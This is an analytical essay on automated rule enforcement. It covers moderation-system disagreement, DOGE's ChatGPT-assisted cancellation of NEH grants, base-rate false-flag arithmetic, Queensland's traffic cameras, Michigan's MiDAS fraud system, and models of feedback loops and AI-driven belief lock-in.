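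If one moderation system labels a sentence praising the Klan as hateful and another does not, neither is necessarily malfunctioning. Many people find such praise hateful however politely someone phrases it, and others would reserve the term for attacks on a group. But at least one of the systems departs from the norm that a particular community holds. A platform that chooses a moderation service also chooses a norm, perhaps without realising it.

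The systems did share some tendencies. On average, they scored the same phrases at 0.82 when aimed at people's sexual orientation and 0.79 when aimed at their race, but only 0.56 when aimed at groups defined by education. This roughly follows the legal idea of protected characteristics, a defensible norm that Fasching and Lelkes had not asked the systems to apply.

The test sentences were artificial and in English, and lacked the coded language and surrounding conversation of real posts. A platform could presumably reduce the disagreement by supplying a definition. The systems date from 2024 and early 2025, so the individual scores may not apply to current products.

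Comparing systems with each other does not show how well any of them matches human judgement. *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025) compared four language models with labels that people had given to three collections of text. On one collection, nearly all the models frequently disagreed with the human labels on more than 70 per cent of the items. Disagreement this large suggests that the models and the labellers were using different categories, but it does not show whose categories were better.

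Automated moderation can misread the way particular groups speak. *Who Speaks Matters* (2024) found that language models sometimes changed their verdict on a text when the researchers added signs of the speaker's ethnicity, including dialect. A changed verdict is not always a mistake, since a word that is insulting from an outsider can be friendly between members of the group. However, the study also found the models unreliable with dialects and pointed to training data that centres on the West. *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (2025) found that language-model moderators had trouble understanding context in under-represented categories.

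### The humanities grants

In April 2025 the American government cancelled more than 1,400 grants from its National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), worth over $100 million, and used ChatGPT to help choose which ones to cut. The NEH normally consults expert panels and an advisory council before its chair makes an award. The fullest account is McMahon's *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the ruling of the federal judge who heard the challenge to the cancellations.

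On 20 January 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to end programmes and grants for "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) as far as the law allowed. Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) responded by rating their grants as low, medium, high or "not applicable". In March, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House body created that year, took over the review. Both were in their twenties and had no experience of awarding grants or assessing work in the humanities. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for terms such as "equality" and "melting pot", and sorted grants under headings that included "Craziest Grants".

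Fox then turned to the grants that the staff had marked "not applicable". For each one, he gave ChatGPT the short description and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with yes or no, include an explanation, and be fewer than 120 characters long. Fox did not define DEI and later admitted that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood it. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the applications.

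ChatGPT applied the DEI label to a history of how the plastics industry persuaded cities to change their building codes, and its explanation ended with "#DEI". It also applied the label to a study of China's persecution of the Uyghurs, and to a project to recover damaged ancient writings attributed to Moses, with the explanation that the writings offered insight into Jewish thought. A plan to digitise a medical library's flap books was labelled DEI too, with the explanation that it promoted "inclusivity in digitization efforts".

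Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chair, did not know that ChatGPT had written the explanations. He asked DOGE to spare any project whose explanation made clear that it had no DEI component, but Fox and Cavanaugh refused. DOGE then sent the termination notices under McDonald's name. Only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived, mostly archival projects such as the papers of George Washington.

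On 7 May 2026, McMahon ruled that the terminations violated the constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no authority to make them. Feldesman's *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants* (2026) reports that she ordered the agency to reinstate the grants and barred the government from reallocating the money.

DOGE enforced the norm of the administration in office. Congress had set a different norm by law, directing the agency to support work reflecting "the diversity and richness of our American cultural heritage", including the culture of minority and tribal communities. A project to digitise African-American newspapers from California plainly served that purpose, but ChatGPT classified it as DEI because it preserved "underrepresented voices". The administration had the power to act on its norm, but that did not make it the law's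 norm or the public's. The grantees had won their awards under the earlier standard.

Fox's question was also broader than the administration's norm. The president's order concerned DEI programmes and grants, but a project can "relate at all" to DEI merely because its description mentions women or a religious minority. McDonald, who served the same administration, testified that several of the grants did not involve DEI. Fox asked whether a feature was present, much as Balagopalan and colleagues asked people who had not seen the rule, and treated a yes as a reason for termination. Nobody asked ChatGPT whether the order required a particular grant to end, so the case does not show whether that question would have produced better answers.

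ChatGPT's answers may have made little difference to which grants were terminated. Ascher (2026), in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*, writes that DOGE adopted them wholesale as the basis for the terminations. But according to the ruling, DOGE also used keyword searches and the staff's ratings, and another NEH official testified that DOGE eventually targeted any grant that did not fit the new administration's priorities. Since so few grants survived, people may have used ChatGPT mainly to justify a decision they had already made.

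### Whether a written policy is easier to inspect

Defenders of automation can reply that a written policy is more explicit than an official's habits. An official who dislikes certain projects may never say so, but a deployer who uses a language model has to put some criterion into words and can store every answer the model gives.

The NEH case partly supports them. Fox's question survived word for word, with ChatGPT's explanations alongside the grants. In some explanations, the only reason for flagging a project was its connection with a race or sex. Ascher calls this a kind of "smoking gun" that is extremely rare in constitutional cases. The government said the exchanges had merely provided context. McMahon replied that DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and adopted the answers, so the classifications were the government's own.

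The challengers had evidence besides the stored exchanges. In 2025 McMahon suspended the terminations on free-speech grounds before the court record contained anything about ChatGPT. She did not then think the challengers were likely to prove that DOGE had exceeded its authority. They later proved it largely with emails and testimony about who had made the decisions. The exchanges probably helped most with the equal-protection claim, which the challengers added after discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over evidence.

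A written policy is easier to inspect only for people who can get hold of it, and nobody outside DOGE could inspect this one while doing so might still have saved a grant. Even McDonald did not know that ChatGPT was involved, and one version of the notice to grantees said that the agency was redirecting its money "in furtherance of the President's agenda". When the challengers sued, the government first produced 27 documents, none of which revealed the use of ChatGPT. ChatGPT's role came out only after McMahon ordered the government to complete the record and it handed over about 3,700 more documents.

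Even someone who had read Fox's eight-word question would not have known what norm ChatGPT was applying. The answer depends almost entirely on what "DEI" means, and Fox left that to the model's general training. The explanations may not reveal the norm either, because the prompt required a yes or no first, so ChatGPT wrote each explanation after giving its verdict. *xList-Hate* notes that most explanations from automated hate-speech detectors are also produced after the fact.

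An inspector can test a model by asking the same question again with one detail changed, which would be difficult to do with an official. Replacing "Black" with "Irish" in a grant description, for instance, would help show whether that word had determined the answer. The inspector would need the same version of the model and all its instructions, including any that seem unrelated to the policy. In *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?*, assigning a language model a different personality type changed which texts it labelled as hate speech.

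## How many errors it makes, compared with human enforcement

Software will misapply a rule to some posts even when the platform and its users agree on what the rule means and the software judges posts only by that rule. Software that judges nearly every post correctly can still be wrong about most of the posts it flags.

### Why most accusations can be false

In a hypothetical case, the platform screens 10 million posts, and 0.1 per cent of them break the rule. The software catches 95 per cent of those posts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest.

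| | Posts that break the rule | Innocent posts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9,500 | 99,900 | 109,400 |
| Not flagged | 500 | 9,890,100 | 9,890,600 |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,990,000 | 10,000,000 |

The software judges 99 per cent of the posts correctly, but about 91 per cent of the posts it flags are innocent. There are 999 innocent posts for every breach, so the 1 per cent of innocent posts it wrongly flags outnumber the breaches it catches by about ten to one.

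In general, if a share *p* of items break the rule, and the software flags a share *t* of those and a share *f* of the innocent ones, the share of flags that are correct is

*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

If 10 per cent of the posts broke the rule, the same software would be right about 91 per cent of the posts it flagged. A vendor's accuracy figure therefore means little until the deployer knows how common breaches are where it will use the software. The proportion of flags that are false also rises as enforcement reduces breaches. If breaches fell by 75 per cent, as the Western Australian minister says seatbelt offences did, about 98 per cent of the flags in this example would be false.

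Detectors commonly give each post a score, and the deployer chooses the score at which the detector flags a post. A higher cut-off flags fewer innocent posts but misses more breaches. A detector that catches 95 per cent of breaches could flag no more than about one innocent post in a thousand if half of its flags are to be correct.

The deployer can also have people check the flags. Suppose a reviewer upholds 95 per cent of the correct flags and dismisses 95 per cent of the false ones. The platform would then penalise 9,025 real breaches and 4,995 innocent posts, so more than a third of its penalties would still be wrong. If a second, equally good reviewer checked the flags the first had upheld, the wrong penalties would fall to about 250, or 3 per cent of all penalties. But that assumes the two reviewers make their mistakes independently, and a post that misleads one may well mislead the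 other.

At a minute per flag, the first round of checking would take more than 1,800 hours, roughly a year's work for one person. The two reviewers would also dismiss about 900 real breaches and never see the 500 that the software missed.

### Queensland's cameras

Queensland uses cameras much like Western Australia's to detect phone and seatbelt offences. The Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that the software made 208.4 million assessments in 2024, sometimes checking one photograph for both offences. It flagged 2.7 million, or 1.3 per cent, for review by staff at the company that runs the cameras. They passed 137,000 to the Queensland Revenue Office, where two people check each case, and the state issued 114,000 fines.

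About 4 per cent of the flags led to a fine. Not all of the other 96 per cent were mistakes in the ordinary sense, because the state uses the software as a filter and deliberately has people check many flags while the software's accuracy improves. Reviewers may also drop a case because the picture is unclear. Still, without the reviewers, there would have been more than 20 times as many fines.

The later checks also reduced the number of fines. The revenue office received 137,000 cases that a person had already approved, and about one in six did not lead to a fine. This caution required people to look at roughly 24 flagged assessments for every fine.

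These figures do not show how many drivers Queensland fined wrongly. The 114,000 fines include some that the state later withdrew, and the audit gives no separate count of those and no estimate of how many offences the software missed. The transport department checks every week that the software's results agree with human assessments, but people and software can agree on a wrong answer. The auditor also found that the department had not completed a full ethical risk assessment, a year after the state introduced a policy requiring one.

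Queensland's cameras also detect offences that are fairly easy to judge. Mark Boothman, a member of the state parliament, said at a hearing on the audit that transport law is "very black and white", according to the Queensland Parliament's *Public Briefing—Consideration of Auditor-General Report 2* (2025). Reviewers deciding whether a joke was hateful would probably disagree more often. Not every camera programme keeps figures as good as these. Smy reports in *Victoria's AI road cameras under fire in damning audit* that auditors in Victoria found inaccurate data collection and could not determine whether similar cameras had improved road safety.

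### Michigan's fraud detector

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency handled tens of thousands of cases without human review. In October 2013 it introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to find people who had claimed unemployment benefits dishonestly. People whom the agency had accused brought a case, *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, in the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. The judge, David Lawson, wrote that MiDAS followed fixed decision trees that the agency had supplied, and called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence".

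MiDAS looked for discrepancies between what claimants and employers had reported. It spread a claimant's quarterly earnings evenly across every week of the quarter, according to vLex's *Cahoo v. SAS Inst*, an earlier ruling in the same litigation. Suppose a woman earned $650 a week for six weeks, lost her job, and truthfully reported no income for the remaining seven weeks of the quarter. Her $3,900 spread over thirteen weeks is $300 a week, so she would appear to have hidden $300 in each week she was out of work.

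When MiDAS found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants who dealt with the agency online had 10 days to reply, and those who used paper had 14. MiDAS had no programming that could determine whether a claimant had meant to mislead anyone, but it classified the discrepancy as deliberate deception if the claimant did not reply in time. It did the same for certain multiple-choice answers, even when the claimant indicated that any false information was unintentional.

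The agency then demanded the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times their value. It billed Patti Jo Cahoo, the first plaintiff, for $34,475, including a $28,380 penalty. If a claimant neither appealed within 30 days nor paid, MiDAS arranged for the government to intercept their tax refunds, and the agency could then garnish their wages.

This procedure moved the burden of proof to the accused, who had to answer a questionnaire on time and in the right way to avoid a finding that they had lied. A consultant had advised the agency to make clear that completing the questionnaire was not voluntary, but the agency's new version no longer told claimants that silence would count as fraud. Some of the accused had stopped receiving benefits long before and had little reason to check for messages. In the Michigan Supreme Court case *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), Teddy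 Broe explained that he missed his notices because the agency had sent them to an online account he no longer used. The agency took his tax refunds before it reconsidered and decided in his favour.

The agency did offer people a way to respond. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, a federal appeals court noted that the four remaining plaintiffs had received notices, could add a statement to the questionnaire, and had several levels of appeal before the state took any money. The court also granted immunity to two of the agency's supervisors. Cahoo admitted that she had deleted some of the agency's emails, though missing a message is poor evidence of fraud.

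### What the 93 per cent measures

The 93 per cent error rate often quoted for MiDAS is the share of fraud findings that were reversed in a first review of cases the computer had decided without any human involvement. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) reports that MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between October 2013 and August 2015. In that first review, the agency examined 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965. The rate doesn't measure how often MiDAS misjudged claims overall, because it leaves out every claim that MiDAS examined and did not question.

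The final review lowered the figure. It covered 62,784 cases in which people had received a penalty and not appealed. Michigan Public (2017) reports that the computer alone had decided 40,195 of these, and that the agency reversed 85 per cent of them. Across all 62,784 cases, the agency reversed about 44,000, or 70 per cent, and was refunding $20.8 million, according to the Associated Press (2017). These figures imply that it reversed about 44 per cent of the cases the computer had not decided alone.

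Staff had some involvement in that second group. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that human involvement halved the error rate. Staff who made fraud findings also used the same decision trees as the software, and an employee who has to treat an unanswered form as proof of fraud will make the same mistake as the software. The consultant had proposed that examiners review MiDAS's recommendations, but an examiner who disagreed with the software would have needed a manager's approval.

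A reversal does not always mean the person was innocent. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) explains why the agency had reversed 6,872 of the cases with staff involvement by May 2017. In 72 per cent of them, the fraud finding had depended on averaging wages over a quarter, a practice the US Department of Labor had since disallowed. The agency reversed these cases unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which were often difficult to get. Some of the claimants may therefore have received too much money, but the state had no basis for a fraud finding if it could not show which weeks they had worked.

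In August 2015, after 22 months, the agency stopped letting MiDAS decide fraud cases on its own. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan later found that the agency's director, Sharon Moffet-Massey, gave the order because staff had told her the system was finding fraud too often. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer at the agency, testified that he had recommended against the decision trees for fraud and that his advice "went unheeded". Michigan later prohibited fraud findings based only on discrepancies that a computer had identified. In January 2024 a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*).

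The software also made repeated mistakes in claimants' favour. According to Michigan Capitol Confidential, state auditors later found that the agency had set penalties too low 49.4 per cent of the time and may have missed the chance to assess another $840 million. The auditors blamed incorrect programming.

### How human enforcers compare

Michigan's system was unusually bad, and human enforcers also have serious faults. *The racial composition of road users, traffic citations, and police stops* (Xu, Smart and colleagues, 2024) compared the drivers on particular Chicago roads with those ticketed by speed cameras and those stopped by police. Levinson, who co-wrote the study, gives its main results in *Police stop more Black drivers, while speed cameras issue unbiased tickets* (2024). On roads where half the drivers were Black, Black drivers received about 54 per cent of the camera tickets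 but accounted for about 70 per cent of the police stops. Where half the drivers were white, white drivers received about half the tickets but accounted for less than 20 per cent of the stops.

The study estimated who was on each road from mobile-phone location data. UIC Today's *Black drivers stopped by police more than ticketed by speed cameras* explains that police reports record a driver's race but camera tickets do not, so the researchers inferred it from the neighbourhood where the city sent the ticket. The figures Levinson gives compare the people punished with everyone on the road, not just with those who were speeding. They are good evidence that cameras lead to more even punishment across races than Chicago's police do, but they do not measure how often either is wrong.

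Levinson's conclusion that cameras "don't have racial bias" is too generous, because a city can still place them unevenly, a possibility he raises himself in the University of Sydney's *Black drivers in Chicago more likely to be stopped by police* (2024). *Chicago Traffic Cameras Issue Most Tickets to Black and Latino Drivers* (Ionescu, 2022) summarises an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, which found that households in mostly Black and Latino areas received camera tickets at twice the rate of those in white areas. Both findings can be true if a camera tickets passing drivers of different races at similar rates but the people who live nearby pass it far more often. The investigation also suggested that road design might play a part.

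Police bias varies from place to place. *Measuring racial and ethnic disparities in traffic enforcement with large-scale telematics data* compared police speeding stops in ten American cities with records of how people drove. For the same amount of driving time and speeding, police in Mesa made more stops in areas with more non-white residents, while police in Houston made more in areas with more white residents. On average across the ten cities, the adjusted rate of stops was only slightly higher in areas with more non-white residents.

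Officers can also disagree about the same person. *Testing for racial bias using inconsistent perceptions of race* looked at drivers whom state patrols in Arizona, Colorado and Texas had stopped more than once. Officers had recorded 9 per cent of them as different races at different stops. They recorded many of these drivers as Hispanic at one stop and white at another, and were more likely to record a driver as Hispanic in counties with more Hispanic residents. Human judgements therefore vary, but partly in predictable ways, so a driver may meet many officers who share the same bias.

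The most common human error in traffic enforcement is probably missing the offence. In New South Wales, about 127,000 of the roughly 133,000 seatbelt fines in 2024–25 came from cameras. At that scale, cameras could have a lower error rate than officers and still wrongly fine more people. For example, if officers issued the other 6,000 fines and got 5 per cent of them wrong, they would wrongly fine 300 people, while cameras with a 1 per cent error rate would wrongly fine almost 1,300.

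### Whether people comply

Missing fewer breaches is useful if it leads people to follow the rule. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, tested whether it does, using 412 million Facebook comments. One of the three researchers worked for Facebook's owner, Meta. Facebook's software scored each comment for violence and incitement, hid comments above one score and deleted those above a higher one. Comments just above and just below a cut-off are nearly identical in content, so comparing what happened afterwards shows the effect of hiding or deleting a comment almost as well as an experiment would.

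After a comment was deleted, its author broke the rules less often. The author also commented less at first, but only the drop in rule-breaking lasted. In threads with 20 or fewer comments, other people broke the rules less often too. Hiding a comment had no clear effect, though authors weren't warned when a comment was hidden, as they were when one was deleted.

The study counted a later comment as breaking the rules if Facebook hid or deleted it, so a drop in violations could mean that users became less aggressive or that they learned which words set off the software. The study also did not check whether the deleted comments deserved deletion. If mistaken deletions deter people as well as correct ones, users will start to avoid posting comments that the rules allow, and the platform's figures will show this as better compliance.

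### Errors that repeat

Whether errors become entrenched depends at least as much on their pattern as on their number. A camera that misreads 2 per cent of photographs at random will rarely fine the same driver wrongly twice. One that always mistakes the strap of a medical device for a badly worn seatbelt may have a much lower error rate, but it will flag the wearer on every trip. MiDAS made this second kind of error. Like Australia's Robodebt scheme, it averaged people's income, so anyone who had worked for part of a quarter and claimed benefits for the rest was liable to the same false accusation, and could face it again after the next spell of casual work. If human officers had handled these cases, one of them might at least have noticed the mistake.

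Another advantage of inconsistency between officers is that someone who is penalised can complain that another person did the same thing and was not. Software that makes the same mistake about both people looks fair, and neither can point to someone who was treated better. If several deployers use the same model, there may be no such person elsewhere either.

Repeated errors are easier to correct once someone finds the cause. Michigan could trace thousands of false accusations to one formula, while a reviewer looking for the scattered mistakes of a hundred officers would have to reopen every file. But finding the cause requires looking at many cases together, which a person who receives a single notice cannot do. Anyone assessing a system should ask for its reversed decisions sorted by cause, and for a check on a random sample of the decisions that nobody challenged. In Michigan, appeals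 resolved only 4,955 fraud cases from the MiDAS years, while a later review reversed about 44,000 that nobody had appealed.

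## Whether errors reinforce themselves over time

Michigan's fraud detector repeated one mistake for 22 months, but the mistake did not grow. The software followed fixed decision trees, so its accusations in 2013 had no effect on how it assessed claims in 2015. Some other systems learn from their own results, so an error can produce evidence that seems to confirm it. This can happen when past offences determine where police look for new ones, or when a chatbot learns what is acceptable from people whom earlier versions influenced.

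Researchers have modeled such loops mathematically. The simplest model concerns police patrols and is the only one discussed here that deals directly with enforcement.

### Patrols that follow past records

Predictive policing software uses records of past crime to direct police patrols. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes crimes that residents report from crimes that officers discover on patrol. Data on discovered crimes can skew the software's output, because officers discover nothing in places they do not visit.

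The basic model has one officer and two districts. An urn holds one ball for each recorded crime, red for district A and black for district B. Each day the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols the matching district. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn.

Suppose that crime is equally common in both districts, but the urn starts with 60 red balls and 40 black ones, perhaps because police used to pay more attention to A. The officer visits A on 60 per cent of days, so 60 per cent of new records come from A. After the next record, the expected number of red balls is 60.6 out of 101, which is still 60 per cent. The expected share stays at 60 per cent however many records are added, so more data does not, on average, correct the initial imbalance.

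In any single run the share varies a little before it settles. Its final value follows a beta distribution with parameters 60 and 40, so it lies between about 50 and 70 per cent in 95 runs out of 100. District A gets less than half the patrols in only about one run in 50. If the urn had started with 6 red balls and 4 black ones, that would happen in about one run in four, because early luck would matter more. An officer who ignored the records and tossed a fair coin each morning would correct the error. After 900 more crimes, about 450 from each district, A's share of the records would be down to 51 per cent.

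With equal crime rates, then, the error lasts but is not expected to grow. When the rates differ, the loop runs away. If the officer finds a crime on 10 per cent of visits to one district and 11 per cent of visits to the other, the urn eventually sends every patrol to the second district, which should get only about 52 per cent of them. This can take a very long time when the rates are so close. The number of records from the first district would typically have to grow more than three-billion-fold before the second district's share of patrols rose from half to 90 per cent.

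This happens faster when the districts differ more and when the software relies on more recent data. Ensign and colleagues ran the model on data from Oakland, California, that Kristian Lum and William Isaac had assembled for an earlier study of drug policing. The two districts with the most recorded incidents had 609 and 379. Based on estimated drug use, the first should have got 57 per cent of the patrols. Ensign and colleagues removed each ball with a probability of 1 per cent a day, to imitate software that relies on recent data, and within 1,000 simulated days the first district was getting all the patrols. A third district, which they picked at random, had only 7 recorded incidents, although its estimated drug use was nearly two-thirds of that in the district with 609. The records were therefore a poor guide to drug use before any software learned from them.

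Reports from residents weaken the loop, since they arrive whether or not an officer is nearby. If reported crimes and crimes officers discover count equally, the model's formula gives the busiest Oakland district about 60 per cent of the patrols instead of the correct 57. Ensign and colleagues stress that reports do not remove the error, but three percentage points is small compared with sending every patrol to one place. The calculation assumes that people in both districts report crime at its true rate, and the researchers acknowledge considerable evidence that they don't. Residents also almost never report some offences, such as wearing a seatbelt incorrectly, so records of those offences consist mostly of cases the authorities went looking for.

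A simple correction is for the software to keep a smaller share of the records from the place police patrol more often. If the officer spends 60 per cent of days in A, the software should keep 40 per cent of the crimes discovered there and 60 per cent of those discovered in B. Of every 100 new records, 60 come from A and 40 from B, so the software keeps 24 from each. The urn then drifts towards an even split. The software could instead keep every record but give less weight to those from more heavily patrolled places.

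A police force can do this without access to the software's inner workings, because it only has to filter the input data. When Ensign and colleagues applied the filter to a simulation of PredPol, a commercial policing program, its predictions fluctuated around the correct rates. The filter still depends on officers discovering crime at its true rate wherever they go. It also cannot help a district that nobody patrols, since there are no discoveries to reweight. Sending a few patrols to randomly chosen places would solve this second problem.

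Every crime recorded in the urn model may be real and every arrest correct, so counting wrongful arrests would not reveal the harm. The harm is that people in one district get caught for things that people in the other do unobserved.

The same loop can arise wherever a system's decisions determine what data it later learns from. A moderation model trained on posts that it flagged and a person then checked gets feedback on its false alarms, but not on the breaches it missed. A hiring program has the opposite problem, since it gets data on how well the people it selected perform, but not on how well the people it rejected would have done. Enforcement by design resembles the hiring program because when software blocks a harmless act, nobody sees that the act would have done no harm. A fixed traffic camera mostly avoids the loop because it photographs every car that passes, though the loop could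 return if the authorities chose new sites based on the number of fines at old ones.

### Evidence counted twice

Errors can also reinforce themselves through people's beliefs. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that a rule is fair. The developer trains the next version on conversations like hers, and the new version tells her that the rule is fair. She takes this as a second opinion, although it partly reflects her own.

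In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue that this kind of double counting could leave a whole population confident of something false. In their model, one AI and *N* − 1 people all try to estimate the same unknown number. In each round, every person takes a measurement with some random error. The AI combines everybody's current beliefs and broadcasts the result, and each person combines the broadcast with their own measurements. The people do not talk to one another.

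Two numbers describe trust. The AI multiplies the confidence that each person expresses by λ₁, and each person multiplies the AI's confidence by λ₂. A value of 1 means taking the other party's belief as seriously as one's own. The group is certain to miss the true value if

(*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1,

and otherwise it is certain to reach it in the long run.

The left-hand side measures how much confidence returns to people through the AI. If each person starts with one unit, the AI collects λ₁ from each of *N* − 1 people, and each person then accepts a fraction λ₂ of the total. With 100 people and both trust levels at 0.2, each person gets back about 4 units for every unit they sent. Confidence multiplies this way every round although nobody has learned anything, while new measurements add only a fixed amount. The measurements soon count for almost nothing, and the group is stuck with the random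 errors of the first few rounds. With both trust levels at 0.05, only about a quarter of a unit comes back, so the returned confidence dies out and the measurements come to outweigh it.

When *N* is 101, it is enough for both trust levels to exceed 0.1, which Qiu and colleagues call a relatively weak condition. They add that larger groups do not automatically lock in, because people tend to give each opinion less weight as the group grows. If the AI averaged its users, giving each a weight of 1/(*N* − 1), the size of the group would cancel out and the condition would become λ₂ > 1. This is a much stronger requirement, because people would have to trust the AI more than they trust their own evidence, though some surely do on some subjects.

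The theorem also does not determine how wrong the group will be. When a hundred people make independent errors, the errors largely cancel in the average, so the false value could be very close to the true one. The model does establish that confidence can grow regardless of accuracy, and that a group in this position would not respond to good new evidence.

To see what might happen with opinions instead of numbers, the researchers had a small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano, play both 100 people and an authority those people consulted. The topics came from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. One was whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the American Supreme Court justice, had failed her own ideals by not retiring after her second cancer diagnosis. The simulated people believed the authority was an expert, but its only information was what they had told it. On all four topics,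 their views converged near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. In the Ginsburg run, their average began near the middle and finished at about 0.9.

The simulated people received no new evidence, so the experiment shows that they converged but doesn't test whether they would have resisted a good counterargument. Qiu and colleagues say that future simulations should include new evidence, since lock-in means that beliefs no longer respond to it. All the participants were also copies of one model, and copies may agree with each other more readily than people do.

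### What the chat logs show

Qiu and colleagues then looked for signs of the loop among real users. Their dataset, WildChat, contains 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had over a year on a website that mirrored ChatGPT. They removed 97,809 conversations, most of which seemed to come from other software using the site. From the rest, they extracted concepts, arranged about 5.4 million of them in a tree with related concepts on nearby branches, and measured how widely the users' concepts were spread across it. The main tests used only the 2.5 per cent of concepts most closely connected with morality, politics or religion.

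They expected this diversity to fall over time. It fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with the cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo. They also expected the trend to turn downwards whenever the site switched to a new version of a model, because the new version would have learned from more recent human data. On the main measure, it did so at all three switches they could test. With other measures, the evidence remained strong for two switches and became ambiguous for the third.

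A further test followed the most active 1 per cent of users and controlled for differences such as language and conversation length. New versions were associated with lower diversity on all six measures, but only two results were statistically significant, and the main result narrowly missed significance.

Qiu and colleagues considered other explanations for the drops. Users may have moved some kinds of work from one model to the other, though this would not easily explain a change in how they talked about values. Some may have left for competitors, but competitors' releases did not coincide with the switches. The researchers say they are not certain why the drops occurred. A new version can also differ from the old one in ways unrelated to what it learned from users. If it were more reluctant to discuss religion, for instance, people might stop raising the subject.

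A larger problem with this evidence is that the measure records which subjects people raise, not what they think about them. Users could discuss fewer moral questions and still disagree about them as much as ever. The chat logs are therefore weak evidence that the loop exists and hardly any evidence that it locks in false beliefs.

The researchers also name forces that work against lock-in. People check facts, and AI models have some abilities that do not come from human opinion. Diversity may have risen in some of the data because users were discovering new things to do with a chatbot. The mathematical model leaves out these forces, and how they interact with the loop is an open question.

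### Assistants that lag behind their users

In that model the truth stands still and people fail to find it. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, ask what happens when the right answer moves. The three researchers work at Google DeepMind, and their model gives every person a personal assistant that learns the person's values and influences them in turn. It uses three quantities:

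- *V* is what the person currently values.
- *M* is the assistant's picture of those values.
- *E* is the set of values that would best suit current social conditions.

For one person and one assistant, the rates of change are

- change in *V* = α(*M* − *V*) + *w*(*E* − *V*)
- change in *M* = λ(*V* − *M*).

Here α is the strength of the assistant's influence, *w* is how quickly the person learns from experience, and λ is how quickly the assistant updates its picture of the person. This λ is unrelated to the trust levels in the previous model. The assistant pulls the person towards *M*, which reflects what the person used to value, while experience pulls the person towards *E*.

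If *E* moves at a constant speed, *V* and *M* eventually move at the same speed but trail behind it. The assistant closes a fraction λ of its distance from the person in each step, so to keep pace it must trail by 1/λ steps. The person then feels a backward pull of α/λ, in units of the speed at which *E* is moving. To keep pace despite this pull, the person needs a forward pull of 1 + α/λ from experience, and experience supplies *w* for each step of lag. The person's lag behind *E* is therefore (1 + α/λ)/*w*, which is the same as

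(α + λ) / (λ × *w*).

The first three rows of the table use the paper's default settings, λ = 0.1 and *w* = 0.05. The last row shows an assistant that learns faster.

| Assistant's influence (α) | Assistant's learning rate (λ) | Person's lag behind *E*, in steps | Assistant's lag behind the person, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 20 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 40 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 120 | 10 |
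| 0.1 | 0.5 | 24 | 2 |

People lag by 20 steps even when the assistant has no influence, because learning takes time. A strong assistant multiplies that lag by six, but the distance between the person and the assistant stays at 10 steps because it depends only on λ. Someone who judges an assistant by how well it understands them would see the same small mismatch in the first three rows and have no reason to stop using it. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. They add that a flattering assistant makes the trap harder to escape because it hides even that small mismatch.

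In the simplest version of the model, where the same *E* suits everyone, talking to friends does not help, because friends pull one another towards the group's average and the whole group is late. It becomes useful when people experiment on their own, because their friends can then filter out some of the random mistakes.

The paper's basic model produces a delay, although the paper describes its results as value lock-in. A proof in an appendix shows that the effects of any shock eventually die away. In one simulation, *E* jumped suddenly, and people with strongly influential assistants (α = 0.5) appeared to be trapped. But that run ended 120 steps after the jump, which was too soon to distinguish slow recovery from none. At the default learning rates, the two equations imply that a little over a third of the original gap would remain at that point and would keep shrinking.

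A delay can still do a lot of harm, and it can spread to the norms themselves. Laws and institutions respond partly to what the public values, so Tomašev and colleagues tried a version in which *E* also moves towards average opinion. If institutions close 5 per cent of their distance from public opinion in each step, and assistants have no influence, society changes at half the speed that outside pressures alone would produce. At α = 0.1 the speed falls to a third, and at α = 0.5 to a seventh. The public holds back its institutions, which then give the public less reason to change, an effect the paper calls "double stagnation".

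Whether the delay counts as an error depends on the direction of change. In the model, *E* is the right place to be, but the researchers concede that society may drift towards something worse, such as weaker protection for human rights. An assistant might then protect people by keeping them attached to their earlier values.

### Assistants with fixed values, and adaptive ones

The part of the paper closest to an enforced norm is a variation in which the assistant does not simply follow its user. The developer chooses a fixed set of values, *C*, which also pulls on the assistant's picture of the user with strength *c*. In the long run this draws every user towards *C* with a force of

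α × *c* / (λ + *c*).

Imagine two groups with no contact between them. The values that suit one are at +1, those that suit the other at −1, and the developer has set *C* at 0. If α, λ and *c* are all 0.1, the pull towards *C* is 0.05, as strong as the pull of experience. The groups settle at +0.5 and −0.5, and more time does not bring either closer to the values that suit it.

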